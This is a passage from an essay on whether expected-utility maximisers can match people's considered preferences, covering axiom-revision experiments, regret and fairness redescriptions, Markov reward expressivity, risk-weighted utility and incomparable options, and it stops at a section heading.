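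Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People revised their gambles reliably more often to fit the rule than to fit its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. People who had selected and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This confirms the original finding for that rule, but with a smaller effect.

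In the same experiment, 78% of participants selected the rule and 51% selected its opposite, so at least 29% must have selected both. These people can't have understood what they were agreeing to. At least online, then, endorsing an axiom in the abstract seems to be poor evidence of a considered preference.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who violate independence are rejecting it, but also that people may not recognise these violations because mixtures of gambles are hard to think about. Only the first explanation implies a considered preference that conflicts with independence, since people who can't see the conflict haven't yet considered it. The data don't distinguish between the two explanations, though in the laboratory people gave up the rule in only 16% of independence conflicts.

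Herweg and colleagues think the original design favoured the axioms. A rule about coloured circles looks obviously correct, especially next to its opposite, and the picture doesn't show why anyone might want to break it. They dropped the reversed rules, called the remaining ones "choice assistants", and laid out the gambles to show what each would pay on the same draw. Their 237 participants, mainly undergraduates in Bonn, then reviewed all their choices, including the consistent ones.

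Only 40% of these participants selected branch independence, the axiom that Allais's choices violate. It is a version of Savage's second postulate for gambles with known probabilities. Across the four axioms in the study, Herweg and colleagues classified about 70% of the clear-cut violations as intentional and the rest as mistakes. For branch independence, they classified 91% as intentional.

"Intentional" is a loose label, however, covering anyone who broke a rule, still broke it after the review and ended up not wanting the rule to choose for them. In about 71% of these cases, people had declined the rule at the start and never changed their minds. Some may have accepted the rule but wanted to make their own choices. Others may have clicked through the review without much thought. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had initially selected branch independence, the intentional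 share fell from 91% to 62.5%.

Differences in design account for much of the disagreement between the two studies. Nielsen and Rehbeck let participants revise only their violations of axioms they had selected, so the study missed people who rejected an axiom from the start. Herweg and colleagues included those people but had no good way to tell rejection from indifference.

### Seeing the same question answered two ways

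Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, then showed them their own conflicting answers without asking them to endorse a rule. To make the conflicts easy to understand, the researchers split independence into six simpler axioms. Each requires the same answer to two versions of a choice. One, for example, treats a 50% chance of getting a 50% chance of a prize as equivalent to a 25% chance of the prize. The students saw both of their answers on one screen and said whether it made sense to choose the same way in both questions or differently. They could then change one answer, both or neither.

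Two to four weeks later, 237 students repeated the procedure. At the start, they gave inconsistent answers in 22.4% of the cases where they could have. By the end of the second session, this had fallen to 8.4%. Intransitive cycles fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%.

Showing people that their answers conflict hints that something is wrong. As a check, about half of the review screens showed pairs of answers that were already consistent. The students revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of the consistent ones, so they weren't changing their answers merely because someone had asked again. They could still have guessed that the researchers wanted consistency.

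The results for one of the six axioms suggest that the students were not only guessing what the researchers wanted. This axiom, which Benjamin and colleagues call "Irrelevance of Background Counterfactuals", requires roughly that a choice not depend on what would have happened if chance had gone another way. The students' inconsistencies on it did not decline in either session. If they had only been trying to please the researchers, they should have corrected these answers too.

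The exception matters because it is close to what Allais and Savage disagreed about. In Allais's problems, the shared payoff on tickets 12–100 is the background, and someone with Allais's preferences lets it affect the choice. Benjamin and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that people regard most violations of expected utility as mistakes, but only a hint that they may not regard this one that way.

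Of these experiments, theirs probably comes closest to measuring considered preference. The students spent nearly two hours on the survey over two sessions and judged the axioms through particular choices they could understand. The stakes were imaginary, but they concerned a whole retirement income. Nielsen and Rehbeck paid real money, but their largest prize was $30, which gives people less reason to think hard.

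### Whether reflection has a single end point

So far, we have assumed that each person has preferences that reflection would uncover. People may instead construct their preferences while answering, and how the question is asked may affect what they construct.

In one problem used by Herweg and colleagues, the better gamble has a 38% chance of paying nothing, a 42% chance of €9 and a 20% chance of €30. The worse gamble has a 42% chance of nothing, a 38% chance of €9 and the same 20% chance of €30. When the display showed which draws led to which payment, 52% of participants chose the worse gamble in at least one of two such problems. Another 112 people saw the same gambles as plain lists of amounts and probabilities, and none chose a worse one.

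The fuller display also shows that on one fifth of the draws, the worse gamble pays €30 while the better one pays nothing, so a person who picks the better gamble may regret it. People who hate regret have a reason to respond to this. But if the plain list leads everyone to the better gamble and the fuller display leads many people to the worse one, we have to say which display people should use when they reflect. It's sensible to choose the one with more information, but more information about what might have been may not always improve a choice.

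Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, bases his view of decision theory on the idea that people construct their preferences. He regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy between a real decision and a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. He thinks this analogy is sometimes convincing, but that another argument can be better. If Shafer is right, the tickets gave Savage a reason to form a preference rather than revealing one he already had, and a different argument might have led him to a different preference.

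The order in which someone meets the arguments could then decide where they end up. Suppose a woman feels Allais's two attractions equally strongly. She first thinks hard about the sure million and becomes convinced that nobody should risk it. When she sees the tickets, she keeps that choice and becomes cautious in the second problem too. If she had begun with the second problem, she might have become convinced that $5 million is worth a slightly smaller chance of winning, and then become bold in both. Either way, she ends up with consistent preferences that she endorses, but the utility of a million must be above 10/11 on the earlier scale for the first set and below it for the second.

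This thought experiment would be hard to test on one person, because nobody can unhear an argument. Benjamin and colleagues offer some evidence of convergence, since repeated reconsideration kept making their students more consistent. But people can become consistent without converging on the answers they would have reached by another route, as the woman in the example does on both paths.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that there are many ways to idealise a person, and that they may lead to different values. This is a problem for the common view that what someone should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value, one who knew more and had thought for longer. We could give the person more facts, more time, different company or a better memory, in any order. We need some standard to pick the right procedure, and taking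 it from the person's idealised values would be circular. Carlsmith still thinks that people can make mistakes by the standards of what they already value, like Savage's man with the car radio, and that they can decide to trust a particular way of reflecting. He doubts that any one procedure has special authority before they make that decision.

Different ways of reflecting might lead people to nearly all the same judgements, but that is an empirical claim, and it may hold for some judgements and not others. Almost any sensible way of reflecting would lead people to stop choosing a smaller chance of the same money over a larger one. It's much less clear that every sensible way would lead someone to require the same chance of five million before giving up a sure million.

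### Matching a person who could end up in several places

If several end points are equally good, the existence question becomes ambiguous. Let *E* be the set of acceptable end points, and write $A \succ_e B$ when the person would prefer *A* to *B* at end point *e*. Some preferences survive however reflection goes:

$$A \succ^{*} B \quad\text{exactly when}\quad A \succ_e B \text{ for every } e \in E.$$

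Suppose the person's preferences at one of the end points satisfy the axioms, so that some prior and utility function fit them. Every shared preference is also a preference at that end point, so the same prior and utility function fit all the shared preferences. A maximiser with that prior and utility function will never contradict anything the person would prefer on every acceptable path.

That meets the weaker standard based on Jeffrey's proposal, but not the stricter one of matching the person exactly. The maximiser ranks either the sure million or the gamble above the other, while the woman in the example has no preference between them that holds on both of her paths. Another maximiser, with the utility function from her other end point, would reverse the ranking and match her equally well. Whoever builds the tool has to choose between the two maximisers or ask her to choose.

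The weaker standard is also harder to refute if reflection has several acceptable end points. Suppose a man could acceptably settle on either Allais's choices or Savage's revised ones. No utility function fits both of Allais's choices, but the man takes the sure million in the first problem at either end point, and any utility function that assigns a million more than 10/11 gives the same choice. He is a counterexample only if he would keep both of Allais's choices on every acceptable path and "nothing" is the same outcome to him in both problems.

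## Describing outcomes in more detail so that a utility function fits

A utility function can fit Allais's choices if winning nothing, with the regret of having turned down a sure million, is a separate outcome with its own utility *r*. On the earlier scale, where nothing has utility 0, $5 million has utility 1 and a million has utility $u_1$, the choices then require

$$0.11\,u_1>0.10+0.01\,r\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.10>0.11\,u_1.$$

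If $u_1$ is 0.9, both hold as long as *r* is below −0.1, so losing with regret must be worse than ordinary losing by more than a tenth of the utility gap between nothing and $5 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "refinement strategy" and adds that the missing detail could instead be the peace of mind that comes with a certain prize.

The number for regret can be wrong, because it also affects what the person should choose in other cases. Suppose *r* is −0.2, and we lower the gamble's chance of nothing while raising its chance of $5 million by the same amount. The person should start taking the gamble once the chance of nothing falls below about 0.9%. If someone still takes the sure million when that chance is 0.5%, and still makes Allais's other choice, their *r* must be below −1, whatever the utility of a million. The regret would then be a bigger loss than $5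 million is a gain, and I doubt many people would say that on reflection.

### A coin toss that is better than either result

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a similar problem about fairness. Suppose a doctor has one kidney and two equally deserving patients, Ann and Bob. The doctor doesn't mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either.

If *a* is the utility of Ann getting the kidney and *b* the utility of Bob getting it, the toss has expected utility ½*a* + ½*b*. An average can't be higher than both of the numbers it averages, so the toss can't be better than both alternatives. A different prior doesn't help, because a biased coin also gives a weighted average of *a* and *b*. Preferring the toss also violates independence. The doctor is indifferent between Ann getting the kidney and Bob getting it, so the doctor should still be indifferent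 after each option is mixed half-and-half with "Ann gets it". But the first mixture gives Ann the kidney for certain, and the second is the coin toss, which the doctor prefers.

We can fix this by counting "Ann gets the kidney by winning a fair toss" and "Ann simply gets the kidney" as different outcomes. If their utilities are 11 and 10, and the same for Bob, the toss has an expected utility of 11 and the doctor should prefer it. We can check these numbers by asking how much the doctor would risk for fairness. If a wasted kidney has utility 0, the doctor should accept up to a 1 in 11 chance that the delay for the toss ruins the kidney. A doctor who wants the toss but would accept no risk for it still doesn't fit a utility function, because any bonus for fairness, however small, is worth some risk.

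The new description also explains why the doctor tosses only once. If all that mattered were who gets the kidney, a doctor who preferred tossing to giving it to Ann should want to toss again after the coin came up for Ann. But if the outcome also includes whether there was a fair toss, a second toss adds nothing. I find this repair more convincing than the one for Allais, because a doctor who knew nothing about expected utility could still explain the preference by saying that Bob could fairly complain if he never had a chance.

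Regret and fairness both depend on what could have happened. In *Counterfactual Desirability* (2017), the philosophers Bradley and Stefánsson extend Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which people assign values to propositions, by adding propositions about what would have happened otherwise. A chooser can then value "I got nothing, but could have had a sure million" less than "I got nothing, and had no sure million to turn down". Both Allais's and Diamond's preferences fit this theory, though Bradley and Stefánsson reserve the name "expected utility" for a narrower one.

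In other papers they let people value chances in their own right, which also allows for Ellsberg's preferences. For example, suppose that having a chance *c* of winning $100 has utility √*c*, and that the chooser thinks the sixty unknown balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. A bet on red then has an expected utility of 0.58 and a bet on black 0.41, while a bet on black or yellow has 0.82 and a bet on red or yellow 0.79. So the chooser prefers red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow, while holding a single prior.

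Many decision theorists would rather keep outcomes simple and change the rule for combining utilities. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the rule and put constraints on the utility function instead. He reports that Philippe Mongin and Jean Baccelli think it would be "utterly unpractical" to model regret this way, and concedes that they may be right for some purposes. If so, the utility function would be harder to specify but could still exist.

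### Which outcomes may we tell apart?

If we can count outcomes as different whenever we like, no preferences ever conflict, not even circular ones. In *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome describes Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice can deny that his preferences are circular by saying that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome.

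Under Broome's rule in *Weighing Goods* (1991), two outcomes count as different exactly when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice gives Maurice a good reason to care which trip he turned down, he has four outcomes and ranks them consistently. Otherwise he has only three, and his preferences are circular.

The rule stops the axioms from becoming empty, but it requires us to decide which preferences are rational before we apply the axioms. Broome thinks this is a serious problem for people who believe that rationality requires only consistency. Consistency requires nothing of Maurice if they let him distinguish outcomes however he likes, but if they tell him that he may not care about some difference, they are telling him what to prefer, which goes beyond consistency.

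We are trying to match a person's considered preferences, so we can use a weaker rule, which treats two outcomes as different if the person would care about the difference on reflection. We could ask the doctor, without mentioning the axioms, whether it matters how Ann comes to get the kidney, and then hold the doctor to that answer in every other choice. If someone appeals to regret in Allais's problem but never minds turning down a sure prize anywhere else, they are probably making an excuse rather than describing an outcome they care about.

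### Preferences over things that could never happen

Broome also objected that redescription requires preferences over impossible prospects. For Savage's theorem to apply, a person must rank some acts that lead to the same outcome in every state. One of these acts gives Ann the kidney "by winning a fair toss" however the coin lands. But a toss that she wins however the coin lands isn't fair. It's hard to see how the doctor could have a preference about this act, or why such a preference would matter.

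The problem gets worse if outcomes include the whole menu of options. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, considers someone who would accept either a career in the army or one in the church. If we add a third option, the same army career with $500 more in salary, the original army job is no longer acceptable but the church still is. The person therefore ranks the church above the original army job only when the better-paid one is on offer, and no fixed utilities for the three options can capture this. If we instead treat each career as a different outcome in each menu, Wedgwood argues, the same outcome can't appear in different lotteries, and the lotteries that the theorem needs don't exist.

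This is a good objection to relying on the theorem, but a utility function may still fit without the theorem's guarantee, as the 10 and 11 fit the doctor's preferences. We do lose the usual method of finding the numbers, which compares each outcome with lotteries over other outcomes. We could still measure the value of fairness by the risk of wasting the kidney that the doctor would accept for it. But if every outcome includes its menu, there may be no such test, and many different utility functions will fit equally well.

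### A utility function that always fits

If outcomes may include the menu and the act chosen, we can prove that a fitting utility function always exists. Let *M* be a menu and let *C(M)* be the acts on it that the person would endorse on reflection. Treat the outcome of choosing act *a* from this menu as the pair *(M, a)*, whatever else happens, and define

$$U(M,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a\in C(M)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

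The outcome is the same in every state, so under any prior *P*

$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,U(M,a)=U(M,a).$$

The acts with the highest expected utility are therefore exactly the acts that the person endorses. The proof assumes only that the person would endorse at least one act on every menu. If the person could reach different conclusions on reflection, we pick one. The construction works for the Allais, Ellsberg and Maurice cases, and it would also work for someone whose choices followed no pattern.

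This construction uses a single utility function for every choice, so it satisfies the stricter of the two formulas in the first section. The existence question is therefore interesting only if we limit what can count as an outcome, as well as requiring one fixed prior and utility function for all choices.

This maximiser is useless as an adviser, because to score an act we must already know whether the person would endorse it. We also can't work out the scores for a new menu from the scores for old ones. For twenty options whose results are certain, an ordinary utility function needs only twenty numbers to determine the choice from every possible menu of those options. The menu version needs a separate number for every option on every menu, which comes to 10,485,760.

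The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a similar point in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if twitching has utility 1 and everything else has utility 0.

Giving utility to acts can still have testable implications. Suppose getting a job adds 10 to someone's utility and telling a lie lowers it by 3. This person should lie only if lying raises the chance of getting the job by more than 30 percentage points. The same 3 applies to every job interview, so the person's other choices could show that this figure is wrong.

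Scores for acts can also be useful when nobody knows them yet. In *Approval-directed agents* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. This resembles the trivial construction, because the agent scores acts by what a person would think of them on reflection. But the agent has to predict the ratings, so its choices depend on its prior, and it can act in situations the overseer has never considered.

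The agent's predictions can also be wrong. Suppose it thinks one action has a 70% chance of being rated 9 and a 30% chance of being rated 2, while another would certainly be rated 6. It takes the first, which has an expected rating of 6.9. If these probabilities are accurate, the overseer would prefer the second action in three cases out of ten. The trivial construction never disagrees with the person, but only because someone has already specified what the person prefers in every case.

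### When utility must be a sum of rewards for single steps

Reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding it, usually puts much tighter limits on the utility function. At each step, the software is in some *state*, takes an action and receives a reward. Its total utility is the sum of these rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Researchers call the rewards "Markov" if each depends only on the current step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such rewards can express.

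Suppose an agent goes left or right in one state, arrives in a second state either way, and goes left or right again. We want the only best policies to be going left in both states and going right in both states. Let $l_2$ and $r_2$ be the rewards for going left and right in the second state. Left–left and left–right share their first step, so left–left is better only if $l_2>r_2$. Likewise, right–right is better than right–left only if $r_2>l_2$. No rewards meet both conditions, and discounting the second step doesn't help, because it multiplies both rewards by the same positive number.

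Abel and colleagues prove this for the same task with the action labels swapped in one state, so that the agent must take a different action in each state. They also show that changing the discount or where each action leads doesn't make the task expressible. Another of their examples is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction.

These tasks are consistent. If the outcome is the pair of moves, a utility function can fit them by giving 1 to left–left and right–right and 0 to the other two pairs. The problem arises only when the function has to score each move separately and add up the scores.

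Such failures are common. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and used a linear program to look for a reward function that fit each set. They tested 200 sets in each setting, and in nearly every setting some had no fitting reward function. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were less likely to have one. Some tasks can also be expressed in each of several environments, but no single reward function expresses them in all of those environments, so the order of the quantifiers matters here too.

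Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that rewards can easily make any one policy optimal, as long as that policy always takes the same action in the same state. They set a harder test, in which the rewards must rank all policies as the designer does. The full ranking matters because software often can't find the best policy, and what it does then depends on how the rewards rank the others.

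They prove that a reward that combines several goals can pass this test only if it is a weighted sum of the rewards for each goal. For example, apart from degenerate cases, no Markov reward can rank policies by how well they do on their worst goal. If the two goals are Ann's and Bob's chances of getting the kidney, ranking by the worst goal gives Diamond's preference for the toss, because the toss gives each of them a half chance, while giving the kidney to Ann leaves Bob with none.

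Bernoulli could replace money with its logarithm, but Skalse and Abate show that we can't do the same to a total reward by changing the rewards for single steps. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already collected, and the state may not record this. Their proof assumes that each step counts at least half as much as the one before. It also allows for every conceivable sequence of steps, so suitable rewards may still exist in an environment where many sequences are impossible.

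Another of their examples, the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start", depends on what could happen, much as regret depends on what could have happened. The agent must keep that option open even if it never uses it. In a familiar environment, a programmer could list the states from which the agent can't return and penalise them, but no single reward function works in every environment.

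Using more than one reward gets around some of these limits. Shuwa Miura shows in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that several rewards together can pick out any set of policies that choose a definite action in each state. In the left–right task, one reward could give +1 for left in the first state and −1 for left in the second, and the other could do the reverse. If we accept a policy only when neither total is negative, left–left and right–right pass, while left–right and right–left fail. But the agent is then satisfying two constraints rather than maximising one expected utility.

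Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences Markov rewards can express. The preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth condition, which they call "temporal γ-indifference". Together, the five conditions mean that if we add a step *t* to the beginning of a history *h*, the utility becomes

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),\qquad 0\le\gamma(t)\le 1,$$

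where *r(t)* is the reward for that step and *γ(t)* is the discount. Adding the same first step to two histories can shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse which is better. The left–right task breaks this condition, because going left in the second state is better after a left and worse after a right.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to a language. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own and gets its meaning from the preferences that the whole reward function represents. Two reward functions with different numbers can therefore represent the same preferences. Some preferences cannot be represented by any reward function.

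Without the fifth condition, suitable rewards still exist, but they may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues explain that we can set the reward for each step equal to the change that step makes to the utility of the history. In general this requires remembering the whole history, though a small memory is often enough. If the second state in the left–right task records the previous move, a reward of 1 for repeating that move produces the behaviour we wanted.

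The doctor's preference also requires a record of whether there was a fair toss, and Allais's choices require a record of what the person turned down. Both records are short, and a person could have asked for them before seeing any conflict. A designer who instead keeps adding details until every judgement fits may end up with the ten-million-entry table.

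## Whether the judgements that survive reflection are mistakes

Suppose outcomes are only sums of money, and someone has seen the numbered tickets, heard Savage's argument and still wants both of Allais's choices, as some people in the revision experiments apparently did. No expected-utility maximiser can match this person. But if the choices are a mistake, an adviser shouldn't match them anyway. This person rejects the axioms, so pointing to them can't show that the choices are a mistake. We can instead ask whether a sensible rule for valuing gambles leads to the choices, and whether people who follow that rule do badly by their own standards.

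### Giving more weight to worse outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup than toss a coin for two cups or none. One of them can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to represent both as getting less utility from the second cup than from the first, which is true only of the drinker who can't tolerate it.

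Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a rule that tells them apart. Besides a prior and a utility function, each person has a *risk function* *r*, where *r(p)* is the weight the person gives to an improvement that they have only a probability *p* of getting. Put the outcomes of a gamble in order from the worst, $x_1$, to the best, $x_n$. Its *risk-weighted expected utility* is

$$REU=u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(x_i\text{ or better})\big)\,\big(u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\big).$$

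The worst outcome counts in full, because the person will get at least that much. Each step up from it is weighted by *r(p)*, where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. If *r(p)* = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r(p)* = *p*², an even chance of an improvement has a quarter of the weight of a certain one.

Buchak and her critics use the name Rhoda for a chooser with *r(p)* = *p*². Suppose Rhoda's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

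| Option | Expected utility | Rhoda's value |
|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 1 |
| 10% chance of $5m, 89% of $1m, 1% of nothing | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| 10% chance of $5m | 0.20 | 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 |
| 11% chance of $1m | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |

Rhoda makes both of Allais's choices, while an expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities takes the bolder option each time. The result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of numbers. If a million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility *v*, Allais's two choices require

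$$1-r(0.99)>r(0.10)(v-1)>r(0.11)-r(0.10).$$

Some *v* satisfies this whenever a drop in probability from 100% to 99% matters more than a drop from 11% to 10%. For Rhoda the two drops have weights of 0.0199 and 0.0021, so any *v* between 1.21 and 2.99 works. For an expected-utility maximiser both have a weight of 0.01, so no *v* works.

Rhoda's rule also excludes the choices that hardly anyone defends. Because *r* rises with *p*, she never chooses a smaller chance of the same money over a larger one. So we can accept her rule and still call the dominated choices in the large experiments mistakes.

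### Pettigrew's two objections

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks that Rhoda is an expected-utility maximiser after all, and that we have described her outcomes too coarsely. He multiplies the utility of each outcome by a factor that depends on its place in the gamble. Ranking gambles by the expected value of these new utilities gives the same order as Rhoda's. For example, a gamble might offer a 30% chance of an outcome worth 3, a 30% chance of one worth 5 and a 40% chance of one worth 6. Rhoda values it at 4.14. Multiplying by Pettigrew's factors of 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4 gives new utilities of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and their expected value is also 4.14.

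Buchak points out that the best outcome now has the lowest number, even though Rhoda would rather have it for certain than either of the others. The order also changes if we subtract 5 from each of the original utilities, which changes none of Rhoda's preferences. Pettigrew's numbers then become −3.4, 0 and 0.4, and the best outcome has the highest number again. So Pettigrew's numbers can't measure how much she wants each outcome.

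Each of Pettigrew's outcomes includes the whole gamble it came from. If we asked Rhoda whether $5 million from one gamble was a different prize from $5 million from another, she would presumably say no, in which case she doesn't care about the difference. A maximiser that only had to match her choices could still use Pettigrew's outcomes. But no assignment of utilities to the outcomes she does recognise fits her preferences.

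Pettigrew's other objection is about accuracy. Suppose one bet is worth 100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and a second bet is the reverse. An expected-utility maximiser values each at 50, and Rhoda values each at 25. One bet will be worth 100 and the other 0, so the maximiser is off by 50 on both, while Rhoda is off by 75 on one and 25 on the other. The squared errors add up to 5,000 for the maximiser and 6,250 for Rhoda, so by this measure her valuations are further from the truth however the coin lands.

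Buchak replies that Rhoda considers errors about bad results worse than errors about good ones. More importantly, the value of an act is a judgement of how well it serves her aims, not a forecast of its payoff. This seems right, since someone who pays $600 to insure against an expected loss of $500 need not have misjudged the loss. Buchak does concede that we can no longer think of Rhoda as trying to estimate what her acts are worth, at least on any measure of accuracy that treats good and bad results alike.

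### Turning down free money

The philosopher Rachael Briggs raises a more practical problem, which can be put in terms of Allais's tickets. Rhoda is about to choose between the sure million and the gamble. Someone offers her $100 to hear, before she chooses, whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. Her choice matters only if it is. If it is, she would gamble, because a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the sure million is worth 1.

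Rhoda can foresee this. If she listens, she will in effect have chosen the gamble, worth 0.9901 plus whatever $100 adds, but if she doesn't, she can take the sure million, worth 1. So she refuses both the information and the $100. Yet she could have had both the million and the $100 by listening and then taking the million regardless. An expected-utility maximiser never has a reason to avoid free information, let alone give up money to avoid it.

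Buchak offers two responses. Rhoda could be *resolute*, which means making a plan and sticking to it, so she listens, takes the $100 and then takes the million whatever she hears. Or she could be *sophisticated*, which means treating her later choices as facts to predict. In that case, Buchak argues, the better plan was never open to her, because at no single moment could she choose all of it. Her earlier and later selves are like two people who each do the best they can given what the other will do, but get a result that both would have liked to improve. That is unfortunate, but neither has been irrational. Buchak admits that she can't combine sophisticated choice with the view that the standards of rationality apply to a whole person over time.

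The resolute answer seems better for a person, since few of us regard our future selves as strangers. But it leaves an adviser with two sincere preferences that conflict. On learning that the ticket is among the first eleven, Rhoda would prefer the gamble, but a minute earlier she would have preferred that she not take it. Savage treats a whole policy as one act, which would favour the earlier preference.

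Briggs also argues that Rhoda's rule makes decisions harder to simplify. In Briggs's example, a frozen yoghurt may be cursed and may come with a free topping. The utilities of buying it run from −50 to −30 if it is cursed and from 10 to 30 if it isn't. An expected-utility maximiser can average the cursed cases into a single number and then ignore the topping. Buchak shows that Rhoda can do something similar here, because every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one. She can't group the outcomes by topping instead, because each group would contain both terrible and pleasant outcomes. Buchak suggests that this restriction only steers Rhoda towards the division that matters. It is still a difficulty for someone building a tool, because valuing one uncertain part of a decision may require knowing where its outcomes rank among all the others.

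### Judging an act by its worst expected utility

Rhoda has a single prior and always takes the better chance of $100, so she can't make Ellsberg's choices.

Some people doubt that evidence always supports a single prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three tennis matches. In the first, you know the players are evenly matched. In the second, you know nothing about either player. In the third, you know one player is much better but not which. You have no reason to favour either player in all three matches, so a single prior gives each player an even chance in every match. Yet it seems reasonable to bet only on the first match.

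One remedy is to keep a set 𝒬 of priors, containing every probability distribution that the evidence allows, and to value each act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it:

$$V(A)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{Q}} EU_P(A).$$

For Ellsberg's urn, 𝒬 contains every prior that gives red a probability of one third. If $100 has utility 1 and $0 has utility 0, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0, because there may be no black balls. A bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3, because there may be no yellow balls, and a bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3. The rule produces both of Ellsberg's choices because it uses different priors for different bets.

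Ellsberg's choices also fit milder rules than always assuming the worst. One rule takes a weighted average of an act's worst and best expected utilities, and it fits as long as the best case gets less than half the weight. Another averages the worst expected utility with the expected utility on a best guess that black and yellow are equally likely, and it fits if the worst case gets any weight at all.

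The worst-case rule also runs into the problem with free information. Suppose someone who follows the rule is about to bet on black or yellow rather than on red or yellow, and we offer to tell them whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the remaining choice is between red and black. Once we update each prior in the set, the chance of red is at least 1/3 and the chance of black may still be zero, so this person would switch to red. Hearing the answer therefore leads to a bet on red or yellow, which the rule values at 1/3 in advance, while refusing to hear it leads to a bet valued at 2/3. Like Rhoda, this person must either avoid the information or stick to a plan that they will later prefer to abandon.

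### Two careers and a small raise

Rhoda and Ellsberg's bettors can rank every option, but some people think for a long time about two very different options and still don't find either one better. The usual example is the choice between a career in the army and one in the church, which Wedgwood used to show that a choice can depend on which other options are available.

It would be natural to say that such a person finds the careers equally good. A small raise shows why that is wrong. If the careers were exactly equal, a slightly better-paid army career would be better than the church. But the person may still not prefer it to the church, while of course preferring it to the original army job. No utility function allows this, because we would need

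$$u(\text{army})=u(\text{church}),\quad u(\text{army with raise})=u(\text{church}),\quad u(\text{army with raise})>u(\text{army}).$$

These cases can involve minor choices. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives an example with ice cream. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet still prefer mint with the chips to mint without. Thornley adds that this lack of preference has limits, since he would prefer pistachio to mint with raisins.

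Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that we can describe such a person with a set of utility functions instead of one. The person prefers one option to another only if every function in the set agrees. Two functions are enough for the careers:

| | Army | Army with raise | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Second function | 7 | 8 | 6 |

Both functions favour the raise, but they disagree about whether either army job beats the church.

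Some philosophers think that one option is always better, or that the two are exactly equal, and that we just can't tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we could treat the functions as guesses about the truth and maximise expected utility over them. If the two functions are equally likely to be right, the army scores 5.5, the church 6 and the army with a raise 6.5. A maximiser would choose the church, or the army if it paid a little more. This would be good advice for someone who thinks there is a hidden answer, but a person who denies on reflection that a small raise could settle the matter has a reason to reject it.

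A set of functions doesn't determine what to choose when they disagree. One proposal allows any option that scores highest on at least one function. Another allows any option unless some single alternative scores higher on every function. Suppose the person could also become an army chaplain, which scores 5 on the first function and 6.5 on the second. The chaplaincy comes second to the church on one function and second to the army on the other, so the first rule forbids it and the second allows it. The second rule seems better, because it would be odd to forbid the obvious compromise to someone torn between two callings.

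Incomparable options also matter for software that learns what people want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that much of this software represents a person's values with one number per outcome, when some values may have no common scale. They think learning a single reward function suits narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade one value for another, but not much else. The assumption often goes unexamined. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead.

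Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving each option several numbers, or a range of numbers. Ranges lose some information. In the table above, the army runs from 4 to 7 and the army with a raise from 5 to 8. Because the ranges overlap, they don't show that the raise is an improvement. A set of functions does, because each function compares the two army jobs on the same scale.

### Paying for what you already have

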